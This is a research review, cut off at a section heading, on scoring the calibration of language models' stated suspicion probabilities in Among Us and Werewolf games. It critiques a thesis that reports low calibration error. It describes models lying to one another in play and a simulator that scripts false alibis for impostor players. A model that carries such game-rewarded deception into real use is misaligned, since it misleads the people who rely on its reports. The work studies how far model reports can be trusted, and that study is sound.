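# Calibration of language models' stated beliefs in hidden-role games, and how far it justifies trusting them

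## Hidden-role games and how a model's beliefs are asked for

In a hidden-role game, or social-deduction game, a small group of players knows who is on which side and everyone else has to work it out. Dmitry Davidoff devised the best-known early example, Mafia, at Moscow State University in the 1980s. Werewolf is the same game with a different theme, and the video game Among Us moves it to a spaceship. Members of the informed minority (mafiosi, werewolves or impostors) lie about their roles, while the uninformed majority (citizens, villagers or crewmates) compares stories and votes suspects out.

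Researchers now have large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play these games against one another, partly because lying is part of the game. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, had models play the game of that name, and the models deceived one another over long stretches because the game's objectives rewarded it. The games also let researchers check a model's stated beliefs. A researcher can interrupt a player, ask how likely each other player is to be a secret opponent, and compare the answer with the truth. Such answers are calibrated if the probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the players given a 70% probability really are opponents. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, found the answers of Among Us players well calibrated and concluded that they can support direct measurement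 of detection and deception. How far that conclusion can be relied on depends partly on what the researchers asked, whom they asked and when.

### A game with five players

The smallest setting in Mirakhor's study has five players, one of whom is an impostor. In the example here, the players are Red, Blue, Green, Yellow and White, and Red is the impostor. The game engine, an ordinary program, assigns the roles at random and records them. Each crewmate learns only their own role. Impostors also learn who the other impostors are, and since there are no others in this game, Red knows from the start that the other four players are crewmates.

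Play alternates between action and meetings. In the action phase, the crewmates walk from room to room completing tasks, while Red pretends to do the same and looks for a chance to kill. Players see only what happens within their line of sight. Suppose Red kills White in an empty room, and Blue finds and reports the body. This opens a meeting, in which the four survivors speak over three rounds and then vote simultaneously, either for a player or to skip. The player with the most votes leaves the game. The crewmates win if that player is Red. If Green is voted out instead, Red needs one more kill, because the impostor wins as soon as the living crewmates no longer outnumber the impostors. The crewmates also win if they finish all their tasks, and Red also wins by surviving to the time limit with tasks still undone.

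*Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008) analyzes a formal version of the game of Mafia, which has no rooms or tasks. The residents discuss and then eliminate one player by open vote, after which the mafia secretly eliminates a citizen. Many variants add special roles, such as the seer in Werewolf, who privately learns one player's side each night.

At the meeting, Blue has three suspects. Without any evidence, each has a one-third probability of being the impostor. To improve on that, Blue has to use what it saw and what the others say, some of which is false. The engine's list holds a 1 for Red and a 0 for everybody else, so the researcher can score every probability Blue states against it. Few other settings offer this. When a model judges whether a real person is lying, for example, there is usually no record of the truth to check against. Red's answers need separate treatment because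 Red already knows who the impostor is, so they can test its candor but not its inference.

### Why counting wins is not enough

The obvious way to judge players is to count their victories. In plain Mafia, luck alone goes a surprisingly long way. Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, worked out the odds when every daytime vote falls on a random player. With five players and one mafioso, the mafioso survives the first vote with probability 4/5. The night's killing leaves three players, and the mafioso survives the second vote with probability 2/3. The mafioso therefore wins with probability

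4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15, or about 53%.

Citizens who notice nothing win the remaining 47% of games. Braverman and colleagues proved that random elimination is the citizens' best strategy in a game without detectives, because mafiosi can imitate whatever method the citizens adopt. The proof assumes that players' behavior reveals nothing about their roles. Neither the proof nor the 47% figure applies to Among Us, where crewmates can also win by completing tasks, but a team can evidently win many games without any insight. A single vote can also be right by chance. If Blue picks a suspect at random, Blue is right one time in three.

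Other players' mistakes make win-loss records even harder to interpret. Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026), in *MafiaScope*, point out that a player can lose because of a wrong belief about another player or a poor decision after a correct one, and that the two failures need different fixes. Mirakhor notes that an impostor can win by hiding until time runs out, without deceiving anyone. Win rates also depend on the number of impostors. When Mirakhor had each model play every role against copies of itself, teams of four crewmates won about 94% of games against one impostor and 46% against two.

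Even a large, reliable change in win rates can leave its cause unclear. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran nine-player Werewolf with and without a separate program that gave the players a list of likely werewolves. The villagers' side won 20.5% of 200 games without the program and 39% of 200 matched games with it. Better-informed villagers may not fully explain this gain, because the villagers' side gained more when only the werewolves received the list than when only the villagers did. Gao and colleagues leave the mechanism unresolved, and finding it would require examining how the players interpreted the evidence, since counting more wins would not settle the question.

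### What a language model player receives

A language model agent is a language model combined with a program that describes the situation to it in text, interprets its text reply as an action, carries out the action and repeats the process. In *AMONGAGENTS*, Chi, Mao and Tang (2024) built the text version of Among Us that Mirakhor later reworked. Their agent has an observation (broadly, what is happening in its current room), a memory that summarizes earlier observations and actions, and a set of available actions.

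Gao and colleagues specify the contents of a turn most exactly. Their players receive four things:

- the public history of speeches, votes and deaths;
- the private history visible to that role, such as a seer's findings;
- the list of who is still alive;
- the actions that are legal at that point.

Only the engine stores the roles, and it passes each player plain data with no link to the engine's memory. This separation is necessary because if the role list leaked into a prompt, the player could give well-calibrated answers without inferring anything.

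Studies also differ in how much help their prompts give the players. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, give their Werewolf players the rules and the visible events but no strategic advice. Mirakhor's players get much more help. Each keeps a structured note of at most 80 words on where everyone has been. The simulator also checks claims about whereabouts against its own movement log, and when the log proves a claim true or false, it adds "CONFIRMED" or "LIE DETECTED" to the listeners' prompts. An accurate belief at the end of such a discussion may therefore depend partly on the simulator's lie-checking as well as on the model's reading of the conversation.

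### The anatomy of a belief probe

A belief probe is the question researchers ask to elicit a model's belief, along with when they ask it and the format of the answer. Chi and colleagues used a loose early form, an "interviewer" who repeatedly asked players about their memory, plans and reasoning during the game. Later probes are narrower, so that researchers can check the answers against the game engine's record.

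The timing of a question determines what evidence the answer can reflect. Mirakhor questions every living player twice per meeting, before anyone has spoken and again after the last round of discussion, immediately before the vote. In the example, Blue's first answer rests on what Blue saw around the map, and the difference between the two answers measures what the discussion added. Karpov and colleagues question all living players after each public message, which yields a nearly continuous record but requires several extra model calls per player each time.

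Studies also word the question differently. Mirakhor asks for the probability that each other living player is an impostor and, separately, how the player intends to vote. Karpov and colleagues use one probe that asks for a ranking "from most to least suspicious" and another that asks for each player's role with a stated confidence, where "Unknown" is a permitted answer. These probes can give conflicting pictures of what a model believes. In one of their recorded games, a player called Bailey moved Gray to the top of its suspicion ranking, while its role report, given at the same step and with the same evidence, still labeled Gray a villager with confidence 75 out of 100. A researcher who used only the ranking would have reached a different conclusion about Bailey's beliefs than one who used only the role report. The format also limits the scoring, since a ranking can be checked for whether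 it orders the suspects correctly but not for calibration, because it contains no probabilities.

The last element is privacy. Other players should not see the model's answer, or the probe becomes a move in the game. The answer should also stay out of the model's context on later turns, since a model that rereads its earlier verdict may keep defending it.

MafiaScope, the system of Karpov and colleagues, copies the player's conversation, adds the question to the copy and logs the reply. The game then continues from the original conversation, which contains neither the question nor the reply. Researchers can choose to show a player's earlier answers in later probes, but Karpov and colleagues warn that this may anchor the later answers. Mirakhor's protocol specifies the timing, wording and format of the probes, but not whether the answers appear in the player's later prompts.

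### Verbalized and token probabilities

Researchers can obtain a number from a model in two ways. A verbalized probability is one that the model writes out. Asked just before the vote, Blue might reply:

`{"Red": 0.60, "Green": 0.25, "Yellow": 0.10}`

These figures add up to 0.95. Mirakhor's format allows that because each entry is a separate yes-or-no probability and some games have two impostors. If a crewmate knew that there was exactly one impostor, who was still alive, the figures would have to add up to 1 to be coherent.

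A token probability comes from a step before any writing. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and for each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers put the question "Is Red the Impostor?" and read off those probabilities. Suppose the model puts 0.42 on "Yes" and its variants, 0.18 on "No" and its variants, and the remaining 0.40 on other words. The token probability is the share of "Yes" within the two:

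0.42 / (0.42 + 0.18) = 0.70.

The division discards the total weight, 0.40. Weights of 0.042 and 0.018 would also give 0.70, although a model with those weights was unlikely to answer the question at all. The commercial providers in Mirakhor's study also do not release token probabilities, so these are available for only 11 of its 21 models.

Blue has now given 0.60 and 0.70 for the same suspect at the same moment. Mirakhor treats the verbalized figure as what the player is willing to communicate, which may be hedged or, if the player is an impostor, chosen to keep up a cover story. On this view, the token figure is closer to the model's internal estimate. That hypothesis is reasonable, but the format alone does not establish it, because a model playing an impostor could lean toward a false "No" in a one-word answer just as it could write a false number.

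### Three things called "belief"

So far, "belief" has meant the answer a model gives while it is playing. For example, a researcher might ask Blue what it believes about Red after Blue has seen the rooms and spoken in the meeting, but before it votes. Mirakhor collects beliefs of this kind, as do Karpov and colleagues. Researchers also use the word for two other quantities.

One approach is to ask a model that only reads the game. Yang and colleagues took 200 completed seven-player Werewolf games and selected 1,224 messages in which one player suspects or accuses another. They showed 40 configurations of openly downloadable models the history up to each message, as one surviving villager would have seen it. Each rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly village-side) to +3 (strongly wolf-side), then read the accusation and stated how far its ratings moved. This design has the advantages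 that the questions cannot disturb a finished game and that all the models judge the same evidence. But the model being asked did not play the game and has no vote. Its ratings show how it interprets a text, which may differ from what the player in the villager's seat would have answered. The ratings are also not probabilities, so calibration does not apply to them until someone decides what probability each rating stands for.

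The other is a number that a program computes outside any language model. Gao and colleagues maintain such estimates for their Werewolf players. Their program works in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and after each event it applies the rule

new log-odds = old log-odds + w × d × c,

where w is the weight of that type of event, d the direction in which it points and c the credibility of its source. A villager among nine players, three of them werewolves, starts at 3/8, or 37.5%, for each of the others. Take an accusation with w = 1 and d = +1. From a trusted speaker (c = 0.8) it raises the estimate for the accused to about 57%, and from a distrusted one (c = 0.2) to about 42%. These values are invented for illustration, but the real ones are also set by hand,

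 and Gao and colleagues state that the rule carries no guarantee of calibration. The program can run in the background, where the player never sees its output, or place a summary in the player's prompt, which the player is free to ignore. If its estimates turned out to be well calibrated, the credit would go to the people who chose the weights. The language model in the villager's seat might still hold a quite different view of the accused, and the only way to find out would be to ask it.

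## How calibration is scored, and what a good score leaves open

Calibration can only be judged over many answers. If Blue gives Red a 70% probability of being the impostor and Red turns out to be a crewmate, Blue may still have judged the evidence well, because about three in ten suspects given that probability should be crewmates. Researchers therefore collect answers from many meetings, group them by stated probability and count how often the suspects in each group were impostors. Much of the method comes from weather forecasting, where the test is whether it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

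### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share of impostors on the vertical axis. Because players state many different numbers, researchers usually divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, for example ten of equal width, and plot one point per bin. If the answers are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the answers in that bin were too high, and a point above it means they were too low.

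The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the usual formula for yes-or-no outcomes:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |f_k − s_k|,

where N is the number of answers, n_k the number in bin k, s_k the average stated probability in that bin and f_k the share of its suspects who were impostors. An ECE of 0.05 means that the stated and observed figures differ by five percentage points on average.

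Suppose three forecasters each judge four suspects, exactly one of whom is the impostor, over many meetings.

- Forecaster A gives every suspect 25%.
- Forecaster B gives one suspect 70% and the other three 10% each. The 70% suspect is the impostor in 70% of meetings, and each of the others in 10%.
- Forecaster C picks the same favorite as B every time, but gives that suspect 100% and the others 0%.

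A's diagram has a single point, at 25% on both axes, so A's ECE is 0. B's two points also lie on the diagonal, and B's ECE is 0 too. C's suspects at 100% are impostors only 70% of the time, a gap of 0.30, and those at 0% are impostors 10% of the time, a gap of 0.10. A quarter of C's answers are in the first group and three quarters in the second, so

ECE = 1/4 × 0.30 + 3/4 × 0.10 = 0.15.

By this measure A ties with B, and C is the worst of the three. Yet A uses only the number of suspects and impostors, while C identifies the impostor in seven meetings out of ten, so crewmates would vote much better by following C.

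### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 for an impostor and 0 for anyone else. Lower is better. A's score is the same in every meeting:

(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4 = 0.1875.

B scores 0.03 in a meeting where its favorite is the impostor and 0.33 in one where its favorite is innocent, and its average over all meetings is 0.12. C scores 0 when it is right and 2/4 = 0.5 when it is wrong, because it then makes two errors of the largest possible size, one about the innocent favorite and one about the impostor. Since C is wrong 30% of the time, its average is 0.15. The Brier score ranks B first, C second and A last.

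C's certainty still worsens its score. An all-or-nothing accuser who is right with probability a has a Brier score of (1 − a)/2, which is lower than A's 0.1875 only if a exceeds 62.5%. An accuser who was right 60% of the time would score worse than A despite knowing far more.

Not all studies define the score the same way, so their numbers may not be comparable. *Calibration in Context* (2026), for example, adds up the squared errors over all possible answers to a question. Treating "who is the impostor?" as one question with four possible answers would give B 0.48 instead of 0.12.

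### Why honesty pays under one score and not the other

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating what they really believe. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, call any departure from this "hedging" and consider it undesirable for a score to reward it. The Brier score passes the test. If a player believes that Red is the impostor with probability q but states p, the expected penalty is

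q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The player can change only the last term, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. If the player's belief is 0.70, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.70 and 0.30 for stating 1.

ECE is not a proper score, because a forecaster can do just as well or better by not reporting what it believes. If Forecaster B ignored everything it knew and said 25% for every suspect, as A does, its ECE would still be 0. In a finite sample, its measured ECE would even improve. Exactly one suspect in four is the impostor in every meeting, so A's measured ECE is 0 however many meetings there are. B's favorite might be the impostor in 66 or 73 meetings out of 100, and each such deviation from 70 counts as calibration error.

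*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Suppose the true probabilities of many events lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always says 50% has an ECE that shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. A forecaster who states each true probability almost never repeats a number, so without binning each answer forms its own group and the ECE is at least 1/3. Hartline and colleagues show that the other calibration measures known at the time also favor a constant answer.

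They then construct a measure that does reward honesty, but their proof assumes that outcomes are independent. Outcomes for suspects in the same meeting are not independent, because if Red is the only impostor, Green cannot be one. In the four-suspect example, A would still get a perfect score on the new measure and B would not.

The Brier score is not a measure of calibration, because a reader can't tell from B's score of 0.12 that B is perfectly calibrated. Researchers have to split the score into components to separate calibration from knowledge.

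### Splitting the Brier score

Murphy, a meteorologist, published the standard three-part split in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). With one bin for each distinct stated probability,

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration term is the weighted average of (s_k − f_k)², so it resembles ECE with the gaps squared. Resolution is the weighted average of (f_k − f)², where f is the base rate, the share of all judged suspects who were impostors. Resolution is large when the share of impostors differs widely between groups. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), which depends on the game, not on the forecaster. With one impostor among four suspects, it is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

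The skill score compares a forecaster with one who always states the base rate:

skill = 1 − Brier score / Brier score of the base-rate forecaster.

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1 and the base-rate forecaster, here A, a skill of 0. The three forecasters compare as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0675 | 0.0675 |
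| Uncertainty | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Skill score | 0 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

B and C have the same resolution because they sort the suspects identically and differ only in the numbers they attach. A researcher who knew C's record could replace each 100% with 70% and each 0% with 10%, which would make C's answers the same as B's. No such replacement would help A, because its answers do not distinguish one suspect from another. Zhu and Ebert explain in a guide to checking weather forecasts that statistical correction can fix calibration but cannot improve resolution. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) counts a forecast as useful when its resolution exceeds its calibration term, which is the same as having a positive skill score. C meets this condition, with a resolution of 0.0675 and a calibration term of 0.03.

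Resolution also has a weakness, because it ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a classifier that is always certain and always wrong has the highest possible resolution. In the example, a player who gave the impostor 0% and all three crewmates 100% would have the maximum resolution, 0.1875, and the worst possible Brier score, 1. Such a player does separate impostors from crewmates, and someone who knew to reverse its answers could use them, but teammates who took them at face value would lose. High resolution therefore counts as knowledge on the player's part only if the answers also point the right way.

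The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that every proper rule splits into a calibration part and a part for how well the forecaster sorts the cases. It also shows that two perfectly calibrated forecasters can rank differently on the second part depending on the rule. So when two models have similar Brier scores, it is worth checking whether another proper score, such as the logarithmic score, ranks them the same way.

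### Easy answers dilute the error

ECE is an average over answers, so adding easy ones lowers it. Suppose that C also has to judge 36 players whom everyone knows to be innocent, and correctly gives each of them 0%. In each meeting C now gives 40 answers. The one at 100% still has a gap of 0.30. The other 39 include the impostor in 30% of meetings, so their gap is 0.30/39. The new figure is

ECE = 1/40 × 0.30 + 39/40 × (0.30/39) = 0.015.

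C's error and Brier score have both fallen by a factor of ten, the Brier score to 0.015, although C has no more information about the four real suspects than before.

The skill score does not automatically solve the problem, so its baseline should use everything that is common knowledge when the question is asked. Across all 40 players the base rate is 2.5%, and a forecaster who gives everyone 2.5% has a Brier score of about 0.0244. Measured against that forecaster, C's skill rises from 0.20 to 0.38, because C gets credit for giving 0% to the 36 players already known to be innocent. If the baseline forecaster also gives those 36 players 0%, and gives each of the four real suspects 25%, C's skill stays at 0.20.

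Every player in a hidden-role game knows how many impostors there are and which players survive. Suppose there is always one impostor, and half the answers come from meetings with three suspects and half from meetings with six. A player who only counts suspects will say 33% in the first kind of meeting and 17% in the second, and will have positive skill against a constant baseline of 25%. Impostors already know every role, so their honest answers would also inflate the skill score, and researchers who want to measure detection should leave them out.

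Jolliffe and Stephenson also warn that the skill score is proper only if the baseline does not depend on the outcomes being tested. A base rate calculated from the same sample violates this condition, although the effect shrinks as the sample grows. Researchers studying games can avoid the problem by calculating the baseline from the rules and the list of surviving players.

### Averages can hide opposite errors

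Forecaster B is perfectly calibrated over all its meetings, but it may be miscalibrated on particular kinds of meeting. Suppose that in half of them someone saw the suspect near the body, and B's favorite is the impostor 95% of the time. In the other half there is little evidence, and the favorite is the impostor 45% of the time. If B says 70% in both cases, it is too cautious when there is a witness and too confident when there is little evidence. The ECE is 0.125 within each half, but 0 over all the meetings because the errors cancel.

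A player that said 95% and 45% at the right times, and divided the remaining probability equally among the other suspects, would have the same pooled ECE as B, 0, even though it adjusts its confidence to the evidence and B does not. Its Brier score would be lower, at about 0.099 against B's 0.12.

The same thing can happen when researchers pool models, game sizes, early and late meetings, or the answers of crewmates and impostors. Suppose that players to whom one model assigns a 50% chance of being an impostor are impostors 30% of the time, while for another model the figure is 70%. A diagram that combines equal numbers of these predictions from each model shows perfect calibration at 50%, although both models are miscalibrated there. Researchers who report a pooled ECE therefore need to include separate figures for each model and each kind of game.

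### The choice of bins

Averaging within a bin can also hide errors. If a researcher put all of C's answers in a single bin, the average stated probability and the share of impostors would both be 25%, and the ECE would drop from 0.15 to 0. With one bin, every player whose stated probabilities add up to the number of impostors has an ECE of 0, including one who accuses at random with complete certainty.

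Narrow bins avoid this but contain fewer answers, which makes each observed frequency less reliable. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this trade-off with simulated classifiers whose true calibration error they could calculate. They found that the best number of bins increases with sample size, and that bins holding equal numbers of answers gave more accurate estimates than the usual bins of equal width. Most suspects in a hidden-role game are innocent, so equal-width bins may hold only a few answers at the top of the scale, where the accusations that matter most fall.

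### Sampling noise makes good forecasters look bad

ECE adds up the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so chance deviations in different bins don't cancel out. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will therefore have a positive ECE in almost any finite sample. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 answers and 15 bins each time, and its ECE was consistently substantial. The distortion was greatest for well-calibrated models.

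Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, derive an approximate formula for the expected ECE at a given sample size. For a calibrated forecaster whose answers within each bin are nearly equal, it reduces to

expected ECE ≈ √(2/π) × Σ (n_k / N) × √(f_k(1 − f_k) / n_k).

The last square root is the standard error of the observed frequency in a bin, and √(2/π), about 0.80, converts a standard error into an average absolute deviation. Over 100 meetings, Forecaster B gives 100 answers of 70% and 300 of 10%, so

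0.80 × (1/4 × √(0.21/100) + 3/4 × √(0.09/300)) ≈ 0.02.

B will therefore appear to have an ECE of about 0.02, although its true ECE is 0. The apparent ECE would be about 0.06 with 10 meetings and about 0.006 with 1,000. Using more bins also adds noise. A calibrated player who gave 400 independent answers, spread evenly over ten bins, would have a measured ECE of about 0.05 on average.

A reported ECE of 0.03 can therefore be anything from a real error to pure noise, depending on the number of answers and how they are distributed. Comparing models is risky if one gave fewer answers, since its ECE will tend to be higher for that reason alone. Some alternative estimators subtract an estimate of the noise, and Roelofs and colleagues found one of these to be especially accurate for calibrated models. A simpler precaution is to report the ECE that a perfectly calibrated player would get with the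 same answers and the same number of games.

### Answers from one game are not independent

The formula assumes that answers are independent, which is rarely true in hidden-role games. The crewmates at a meeting all hear the same speeches and judge the same impostor, so a convincing lie can mislead all of them. A player questioned before and after a discussion, or after every message, will often repeat roughly the same answer. An experiment with thousands of answers may contain only a few dozen independent assignments of roles.

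Suppose B's 100 sets of answers come from only ten games, and in each game B gives the same answers ten times. The repeats add no information, so the expected ECE is about 0.06, the same as for ten meetings. A researcher who applied the formula to all 400 answers would expect 0.02 and might mistake the difference for miscalibration. Ten lucky games can also make a poorly calibrated player look well calibrated.

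The usual remedy is to resample whole games. From an experiment with 50 games, the researcher draws 50 at random, allowing the same game to be drawn more than once, and recalculates the score using every answer from each game drawn. The researcher repeats this perhaps a thousand times, and the spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on which games were in the experiment. Resampling individual answers instead would treat the ten repeats as ten independent observations and make the result look too certain. But resampling games doesn't remove the upward bias in ECE, which needs a separate correction.

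### Calibration without knowledge

Even with unlimited data and independent answers, a good calibration score would not show how much the forecaster knows. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, noted that someone who always gives the long-run frequency of rain as their forecast is well calibrated. His main result concerns coherent forecasters, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability. He proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each day whether it rained must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run.

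The theorem describes the forecaster's own expectations and does not guarantee that they come true. A coherent forecaster with a hopeless theory of the weather is just as certain of being calibrated and, as Dawid pointed out, must dismiss any evidence of miscalibration as bad luck. He regarded this as a serious problem for the theory of coherence. Kadane and Lichtenstein's *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) showed that, without daily feedback, a coherent forecaster should expect to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if the forecaster considers them independent. Suspects in one game are not independent, because evidence against one usually helps to clear the others.

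Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, asked whether a forecaster could guarantee calibration whatever happened. They treated the problem as a game in which Nature picks the outcomes and the forecaster picks a method. Nature can always defeat a method that involves no chance. For example, if it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. But a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random, so that Nature cannot anticipate them exactly, can bring the stated and observed frequencies as close together as desired.

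Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing how Nature chooses the weather. A forecaster who did know could announce the true probability each day, rounded to the nearest of N permitted values. So for every strategy of Nature's there is a reply that achieves calibration. The minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games with a finite number of strategies, then implies that a single randomized strategy works against all of Nature's strategies. Hart also shows that after N³ forecasts the expected calibration error is at most 1/N, so 1,000 forecasts are enough to bring it down to 0.10.

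The forecaster in this proof needs no understanding of the weather. It uses only the record of past forecasts and outcomes, which may be irrelevant to what happens next, as *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) explains. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) conclude that Brier scores test expertise better than calibration alone. In their example, the weather alternates between rain and sunshine. One forecaster predicts each day correctly with certainty, and another gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25.

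This theory does not explain how a language model becomes calibrated in a hidden-role game. Foster and Vohra's method requires adjusting forecasts to the results of earlier games, which a model cannot do if it never learns them. A much easier way to be calibrated is to divide the number of impostors, which the rules usually state, by the number of suspects. This gives Forecaster A's answer, which is calibrated from the first game onward. Low calibration error in these games is therefore weak evidence of social reasoning unless the answers also have resolution.

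Calibration is still worth having because people who act on the stated probabilities, for example by voting against any suspect above 60%, need to be able to take them at face value. Foster and Hart (2026) show that forecasts are calibrated exactly when people who act on them have no regret, meaning they could not have done better in the long run by consistently choosing a different action whenever a particular forecast came up. This guarantee covers only the forecasts they received, so a person who follows Forecaster A will decide no better than someone with no information could.

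### Calibration within subgroups

A stricter test requires the answers to be calibrated within subgroups as well as overall. Among suspects given 70%, about 70% should be impostors both in the group seen near the body and in the group not seen there. Forecaster B, who said 70% when the true figures were 95% and 45%, would fail this test. Forecaster A would also fail if the share of impostors differed between the groups.

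Dawid's theorem suggests why such tests are informative. It applies to any selection of days, as long as the decision to include a day does not depend on that day's outcome. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who ignores the order of events and predicts rain with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days out of n. If the frequency of rain settles down, these forecasts will be calibrated overall. But if rainy days tend to follow one another, checking only the days after rain will reveal the error. In a game, one could similarly check a player's answers separately for suspects whom others have accused, suspects with a confirmed alibi and suspects who have said little.

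Groups may depend on anything the player could have known when it answered, including its own role, but not on the hidden roles it was trying to infer. Grouping by hidden role can make a calibrated player look miscalibrated. For example, Forecaster B gives the impostor 70% in seven meetings out of ten and 10% in the other three, an average of 52%. If a researcher scored only the probabilities given to real impostors, B would seem badly underconfident, because everyone in that group is an impostor, even though its answers are perfectly calibrated.

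*Predictions as statements and decisions*, a theoretical study of forecasting, takes this idea to its limit by requiring calibration at each value of the available information. It notes that forecasts can have good calibration and good resolution and still fail this test. A player who passed it would be using all the information as well as anyone could. With a limited set of groups, passing shows only that the answers take account of the features that define those groups. Even this does not require deep understanding, since a forecaster with feedback can guarantee calibration on a whole list of such groups at once, as *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* proves.

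Subgroup tests also need far more data. Four hundred answers divided into ten groups and ten bins leave an average of four per cell, so few that chance alone would produce large gaps across the cells. Researchers therefore have to choose a few groups, preferably before seeing the results. For hidden-role games, the most useful groups separate strong evidence from weak, because a player who only counts the suspects will give the same answer in both cases.

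## The Among Us study that found stated beliefs well calibrated

The main evidence that language models' answers in hidden-role games are well calibrated comes from AmongUs-X, a benchmark that Mirakhor built for a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. Mirakhor reports calibration errors of one or two percentage points over more than four million answers. Other figures in the thesis point to errors about ten times as large, and the low reported errors probably result from a surplus of answers about innocent players.

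### The models and the games

AmongUs-X draws on earlier text versions of Among Us, including the sandbox of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, and adds belief probes at fixed points in every meeting. Mirakhor ran 21 models through 8,718 games in four set-ups. Eleven of the models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. The other ten are closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, available only as a service.

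| Crewmates | Impostors | Time limit (steps) | Impostors among a crewmate's suspects at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 20 | 25% |
| 5 | 1 | 30 | 20% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 | 40% |
| 5 | 2 | 40 | 33% |

A crewmate judges everyone except itself, so in the largest set-up two of its six suspects are impostors. The share of suspects who are impostors rises as crewmates die. It can fall if a vote removes one of two impostors, but never below one in five (20%), because the game ends once no impostor is left.

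In the 1,920 self-play games, copies of a single model played every role. The open-weight models played 120 of these games each and the closed models 60. In the 6,798 cross-play games, one model played all the crewmates and another all the impostors, and each pair of models then swapped sides. Cross-play covered 20 models and left out GPT-5.4, which was too expensive to include. Open-weight models played each other in 6,000 of the cross-play games, so the pooled cross-play results mostly describe those models.

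### Help from the simulator

The structured note that each crewmate keeps also contains suspicion scores for the other players, based on their movements, task progress and how close they were to a body. When Blue is probed on how likely Red is to be the impostor, Blue's prompt may therefore already contain Blue's own running score for Red.

The simulator also separates what a player saw from what the player only heard. It labels meeting speeches as unverified hearsay, and it marks any kill or vent use within the player's line of sight as confirmed eyewitness evidence. Vents are shortcuts that only impostors can use, so seeing someone use one identifies them as an impostor, as does seeing them kill. In meetings, the simulator assigns each speaker a part that matches their evidence, such as "Prosecutor" for an eyewitness and "Bystander" for someone with little to report. The three rounds of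 discussion move from testimony to cross-examination to final arguments.

The simulator also helps impostors. After a kill, it picks a false alibi for the killer and offers a choice of lies, such as framing a crewmate or claiming to have seen the victim alive elsewhere. A filter rejects speeches in which an impostor confesses. But the simulator's lie-checking covers impostors too, so as Mirakhor describes the rules, it could give Red a false alibi and then flag it as false to Blue.

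Mirakhor also tested players without some of these aids. Players with free-form memory made false claims about where they had been at a rate of 64.5% per meeting, compared with 7.8% for those with the structured note. The benefit of the structured debate is harder to judge. Without it, the accuracy of ejections drops from 76.2% to 54.5% according to the paper's text, but the accompanying chart shows the rate of successful ejections dropping only from 40.2% to 33.3%. Mirakhor did not compare calibration with and without the aids in these tests. The calibration results therefore apply to models with the simulator's help, and players who had only the conversation might do considerably worse.

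### The headline result

The calibration test covers only the answers crewmates gave after the discussion, just before the vote. Mirakhor paired each answer about another living player with that player's true role, sorted the pairs into 15 equal-width bins, and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE).

In cross-play, the ECE of the verbalized probabilities ranged from 0.005 to 0.018 across the 20 models. The 11 open-weight models also gave token probabilities, whose ECE ranged from 0.009 to 0.021. Pooled over all models, the ECE was 0.009 for verbalized probabilities and 0.012 for token probabilities. Mirakhor concludes that the verbalized answer is "a faithful posterior, not a hedged or sycophantic one". A posterior is a probability updated on evidence, and a sycophantic one would be shaped to please the questioner. In the introduction, Mirakhor goes further and describes the answers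 as faithful signals of the models' internal reasoning.

Even if the figures are right, they do not show that the models' stated beliefs can be trusted, because a player who only counted the suspects and gave each the same probability would be just as well calibrated.

Mirakhor compares the models with a "constant-predictor" ECE of about 0.022, the score a player would get by answering 0% for everyone when 2.2% of the suspects are impostors. This baseline is easy to beat. A bigger problem is that a 2.2% base rate is impossible under the rules of the game.

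### Too many innocent suspects

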